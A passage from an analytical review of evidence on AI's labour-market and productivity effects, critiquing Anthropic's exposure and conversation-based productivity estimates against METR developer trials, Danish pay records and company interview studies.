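| Microsoft Copilot score, reweighted | −0.110 | Yes |
| Observed exposure method, consumer Claude, February 2026 | −0.076 | No |
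| Observed exposure method, API, February 2026 | +0.055 | No |
| API conversation shares alone, February 2026 | −0.152 | Yes |

In all three releases that report both consumer and API data, the estimate is negative with consumer data and positive with API data. Yin and Ogut attribute this to differences between the users of the two channels. However, none of the positive API estimates is statistically significant, and API conversation shares on their own give a clearly negative estimate, so the reversal is weaker evidence than it appears. The channels also differ in more than their users, since much API traffic comes from companies' software and may involve no worker in the conversation.

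Reweighting shrinks the estimate based on observed exposure by 93% and the Copilot estimate by 42%. It also weakens the link to official job projections by 45%. When Yin and Ogut replaced observed exposure with other measures in that comparison, occupations with higher exposure in the Copilot data had lower projected growth, while those with higher exposure in ChatGPT data or in a survey of workers' AI use had higher projected growth. Researchers using different data sources could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same occupations.

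These results do not rule out an effect of AI on employment. The reweighted estimate of −0.010 has a standard error of 0.045, so the data are compatible with anything from about −0.10 to +0.08, which includes most of the original effect. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted estimates as the two ends of a range for the true effect. To do so, they must assume that the bias in which tasks people bring to Claude within an occupation runs in the same direction as the bias in which occupations appear, and they cannot test this. They state that the range is not a causal estimate.

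The reweighting may also overcorrect. Observed exposure counts a task as soon as it passes 100 appearances, so nine times as many conversations don't produce a score nine times as high, but dividing by computing's ratio of 9.4 would reduce a score of 75% to 8%. The ratio is only a rough guide to who uses Claude. It makes managers look under-represented, at 4.3% of conversations against 7.1% of the workforce, although they were heavily over-represented in Anthropic's survey.

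The study doesn't refute the Stanford result either. Its main estimates pool workers aged 16 to 64 and stop in 2024, so a decline confined to people in their early twenties would barely show up in them. The 19% gap is based on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, so it doesn't depend on who uses Claude. The finding about automation is more open to doubt because it relies on Claude conversations.

Some researchers don't use exposure scores. The Budget Lab at Yale tracks changes in the mix of occupations in the US workforce, reasoning that any major restructuring by AI would have to show up there. Massenkoff and McCrory report that its 2025 study found unremarkable changes. This method is good at ruling out a large upheaval, but it can miss a problem that affects only new entrants because it combines workers of all ages.

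Freelance platforms record demand directly, because each contract is a separate decision to pay a person for a piece of work. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in the most affected occupations got less work and earned less after generative AI tools came out. Clients can stop hiring freelancers immediately, so these markets may react earlier and more strongly than ordinary employment.

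### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

The best-known forecast of job losses comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In May 2025, he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. His position has since shifted, according to Lichtenberg. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a general substitute for human labour. In May he was more optimistic, arguing that if AI does 90% of a job, people can expand the remaining 10% and produce far more. A month later he said lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology.

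In September, Anthropic published three scenarios for the US job market. Jassem (2026) covered them in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, under a headline that put the losses within four years. In November, Puri (2026) reported another warning from Amodei about entry-level white-collar work in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*.

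Journalists have repeatedly compared these forecasts with Anthropic's data. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presented the January Index report as showing that AI mostly helps people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work. But that doesn't follow from most Claude conversations being augmentation. A graduate who wasn't hired has no work conversations to count, and the conversations of the employee who now does that work with Claude may well count as augmentation.

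Lichtenberg's better argument is that if AI were already replacing junior staff at the pace Amodei described, unemployment in exposed occupations should have started to diverge from unemployment in other occupations. The argument holds for mass unemployment. Amodei's window opened in May 2026, and US unemployment was 4.2% that June, so the fastest version of his forecast has failed. The argument is weaker for entry-level jobs, because the Stanford payroll data do show a divergence, and it comes through hiring, which unemployment rates by occupation largely don't capture.

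The rest of the forecast runs to May 2030 and depends on what future models can do and how quickly firms adopt them, neither of which can be predicted well from current usage. The gap between 33% observed and 94% predicted exposure in computing could mean that most of the disruption is still to come, or that legal limits, software and the need for human checking will keep holding it back. McCrory doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027, but he and Amodei could both be right.

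## Productivity estimates from conversations compared with experiments and pay records

AI could raise productivity well before it changes employment, so payroll data don't settle how much time people save by using Claude. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (November 2025) estimates those savings from the conversations themselves. It concludes that if the whole US economy adopted the models of the time over ten years, they could add 1.8 percentage points to annual growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked. That would double the average growth rate since 2019, which is 1.8% a year.

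### From minutes saved to national growth

Anthropic starts with 100,000 Claude.ai conversations. For each one, Claude estimates how many hours a competent professional with all the relevant context would need to do the work without AI. It also estimates how many minutes the user spent on the work with Claude, including time for reading, thinking and reviewing. By these estimates, the average task would take 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cuts the time by about 80%. Anthropic then takes the median of each estimate for every O\*NET task.

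To get from tasks to the economy, Anthropic needs to know how much each task matters. Claude estimates how workers in each occupation divide their week (programmers, for example, spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code), and government data give each occupation's share of all US wages. Tasks that don't appear in the sample count as no gain. The formula is:

annual gain = 1/10 × the sum over all tasks of (occupation's share of US wages × task's share of the occupation's time × ln(time without AI ÷ time with AI))

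Suppose an economy has only office workers, who earn 60% of all wages, and drivers, who earn 40%. Office workers spend a tenth of their time on reports, and Claude cuts the time for a report from 90 minutes to 18. The natural logarithm of 90 ÷ 18 is 1.61, so the productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.1 × 1.61, or 9.7% over a decade, which is just under 1% a year. Driving doesn't appear in the conversations, so it adds nothing to the estimate.

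If an office worker spends a tenth of her week on reports and AI cuts that time by 80%, it frees only 8% of her week. If she spread that time evenly over all her work, she would produce about 9% more, which would raise output in the whole economy by about 5%. The formula, which uses a logarithm, gives almost twice as much because it assumes that she still spends a tenth of her week on reports and writes five times as many, and that the extra reports are worth having.

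### How far the assumptions move the result

In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million Claude.ai conversations and a million API records, and varied some of the assumptions.

| Assumption | Added productivity growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 |
| Savings discounted for failed tasks | 1.2 (Claude.ai), 1.0 (API) |
| Slow tasks hold back the rest of the job | 0.7 to 0.9 |
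| Both of these | 0.8 (Claude.ai), 0.6 (API) |
| Workers shift towards the tasks AI speeds up most | 2.2 to 2.6 |
| Every task with at least 15 conversations counts | about 5 |

To account for failures, Anthropic multiplied each task's gain by the share of attempts that Claude judged successful. This counts a failed attempt as saving no time, but the office worker has lost 18 minutes and still has to write the report. The third and fifth rows use different assumptions about how easily one task can replace another. A teacher who plans lessons faster still has to spend the same hours in the classroom, so the lower figures seem more realistic for many jobs.

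The last row is the most worrying, although Anthropic mentions it only in a footnote. A larger sample includes more rare tasks, and every task that meets the threshold for inclusion adds to the total. Anthropic set the threshold at 200 conversations in a million because that reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8, so the agreement between the two Claude.ai estimates is not evidence that the figure is right. With a threshold of 15 in a million, the same conversations would imply almost three times as much growth.

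The time without AI is also a guess, because nobody observes it. Anthropic checked Claude's guesses against 1,000 software tickets with recorded completion times. Claude saw only each ticket's title and description, but ranked the tickets by completion time almost as well as developers who knew the code (a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers). On a measure that also reflects how far apart the times are, the developers did clearly better (0.67, compared with 0.46 for Claude), as Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. Anthropic has no such check for work outside software, or for the time people spend with Claude.

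Errors in that second number can easily change the result. Claude is told to allow for relevant work outside the chat, but it can't see that work. If the office worker spends another 27 minutes correcting her report in a word processor, her time with AI rises from 18 minutes to 45. The saving falls from 80% to 50%, and the gain in the formula falls by more than half. Anthropic suggests that this unseen work may be why randomised trials have typically found smaller savings. It lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, as well as trials in which AI made people slower, though many of the trials tested older models.

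People also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. Someone who knows that Claude is good at summaries and bad at the firm's pricing rules will bring it the summaries, but Anthropic applies the estimated saving to every instance of a task, for every worker in the occupation. Some of the work would not have been done without AI, so nobody saved time on it. That extra work may be valuable, but a professional's wage doesn't measure its value, because nobody would have hired a professional to do it.

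### Why forecasts differ so much

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) uses much the same framework and forecasts that total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) will rise by at most 0.66% over a decade. Anthropic's estimate on that measure is 1.1% a year, about sixteen times as fast.

Most of the gap comes from two inputs, the share of work that AI affects and the saving per task. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect about a fifth of tasks and that firms will find it worthwhile in about a quarter of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Anthropic's result implies that AI speeds up roughly 11% of paid working time, a little over twice Acemoglu's share. That 11% is the total gain of 18% over ten years divided by 1.61, Anthropic's figure for the saving per task. The difference in the saving per task is larger, since Acemoglu uses 0.27, an average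 saving in labour costs from early experiments.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024) applied Acemoglu's formula with a more optimistic reading of the research and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. A range that wide shows that the forecast depends mostly on what one assumes about coverage and savings. Usage data can help estimate coverage, at least among people who use Claude, but estimating the savings requires other evidence.

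All these forecasts assume that AI's abilities stay roughly the same. Anthropic therefore says its estimate of 1.8 may be a lower bound, though it concedes that uneven adoption could reduce the gains in the short term. Forecasts in which AI takes over most human work are very different. Anthropic cites Korinek and Suh (2024) for scenarios in which output doubles but wages collapse. Peter McCrory, who co-wrote the November estimate, told TIME that in models like his, labour productivity would grow as fast as GDP. That holds only if the supply of labour stays fixed, so it would not apply if many people stopped working.

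### Experiments with software developers

In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly choose which tasks people do with AI. They can then use the times for the other tasks to estimate how long the work takes without AI, rather than guess. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI models, ran the best-known such experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

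That trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested the tools of February to June 2025, but it remains a strong warning about self-reports. METR's next attempt showed how hard such experiments have become to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more), so both results are consistent with AI having no effect on completion time.

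METR considers these data unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part chose not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, rightly objects to posts that present the second trial as proof of an 18% gain.

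A participant in the first trial also wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that he had held back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. METR's estimates make the average saving look too small because developers withheld tasks that suit AI, whereas Claude's conversations make it look too large because users bring Claude those tasks. The saving on a typical programming task in early 2026 was probably between METR's estimates and Anthropic's 80%, which is a very wide range.

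METR has since tried other methods. It used Anthropic's ratio of time without AI to time with AI to analyze records of coding agents at work, but this still requires guessing how long the work would have taken without AI. It also published a survey in May 2026 that asked people about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Looking back to March 2025, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times, although METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown that same spring. The survey respondents and trial participants did different work, so both results could be right. However, METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group.

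### From time saved to pay

Even when AI saves workers time, their pay may not rise. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard tested this in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of earnings and hours. For the 2025 version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers, in late 2023 and late 2024. They compared changes in earnings and hours between people who used chatbots and people who didn't. They also compared workers by whether their employers encouraged chatbot use, since workers who adopt AI on their own initiative may differ in other ways.

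Users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

A saving of 3% can be consistent with Anthropic's 80%, because someone who saves 80% on tasks that fill 4% of the week saves about 3% of the whole week. The two figures differ mostly because of the share of the week spent on tasks done with AI, which the Danish survey measures for ordinary workers in its 11 occupations. But the survey dates from before most people had used AI agents, so that share has probably grown since.

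Time saved with AI may not raise workers' pay. Workers may spend it checking AI output, doing other tasks, or working less intensely. If they do produce more, the employer may keep the gains, especially where collective agreements set pay or where managers can't see who has become more productive. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers' earnings. Near-zero effects on pay are therefore weak evidence against productivity gains, but good evidence that workers had not yet shared in them. The earnings comparison also leaves out people whom firms never hired, so it would miss a decline in hiring like the one the Stanford payroll study found.

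If AI were adding 1.8 points to annual productivity growth, national statistics should eventually show it, regardless of who kept the money. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review that Federal Reserve staff mostly completed in June, finds that the effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but the review attributes this mainly to factors that predate generative AI. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

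Anthropic's estimate assumes that adoption takes ten years, so the review doesn't refute it. Carollo and colleagues think large and lasting productivity effects are likely and that most of the transition is still to come. But the review does mean that the 1.8 figure shouldn't be used to describe AI's current effect on the economy.

### Inside Anthropic and its customers

Workplace studies can show more than chat logs about what workers do with the time AI saves. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive, up from 28% and 20% a year earlier. They also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, such as building dashboards or fixing minor annoyances, would not have been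 done otherwise.

More than half of the Anthropic employees surveyed said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Some spent more time on a task with Claude than without it, often because they had to clean up its code. Anthropic acknowledges METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains, but points to a 67% rise in code changes merged per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code. This is better evidence than opinion, but it doesn't measure the value of the changes.

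A year later, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) used much better records to follow the same Anthropic employees over time. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, they found that output rose as employees adopted new AI tools. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), code submissions per engineer were 5.1 times their December 2025 level. The researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that engineers added much more code after adopting them. Colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But the engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have done so because they were about to start a big project, which would have increased their output anyway. The researchers acknowledge this problem.

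By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked, and people's attention had become the scarce resource. Even non-technical employees would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, and the share of time that staff spent managing agents had risen from 10% to 22%. Anthropic's formula counts this reading and managing as time with AI, but a single conversation shows little of it.

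The study also found that since early 2025, juniors had fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires and from 21% to 14% of technical staff. But the company tripled in size, as Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) points out. If technical staff also tripled, the number of juniors on staff doubled. An internal survey from April 2026, described in Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, provides more direct evidence. About a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

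Anthropic is a very unrepresentative employer because its staff build the product and get new models early. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing. The results are more useful as a sign of what heavy AI use can do in a software company than as a forecast for other employers.

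In November 2026, *Working with AI* (Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), which shares its title with the Microsoft study, reported on 66 interviews at 58 US companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. Neely (2026) writes in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%.

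The interviews also help explain the Danish result. Among uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and only 7% directly benefited employees, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. One executive found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Time saved this way would not show up in output or pay.

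Other savings moved work to someone else. Some heavy users sent colleagues what interviewees called "Claude grenades", such as seven pages of AI-written instructions for the IT team. The sender's conversation looks very efficient, but no log records the time the IT team spends working out what the sender wants.

Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety and don't present them as a representative sample. All of the companies had bought Claude, and the people questioning them work for Anthropic, which sells it. There was no comparison group of firms without AI, so the researchers had to rely on managers' explanations for hiring less, and a manager facing weak demand may prefer to credit AI. Counting only layoffs among a company's own staff would also miss some of the losses, because nine of the companies had cut back on outsourced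 work such as software development and customer service. Some of the contractors affected were abroad, and US payroll records don't cover them.
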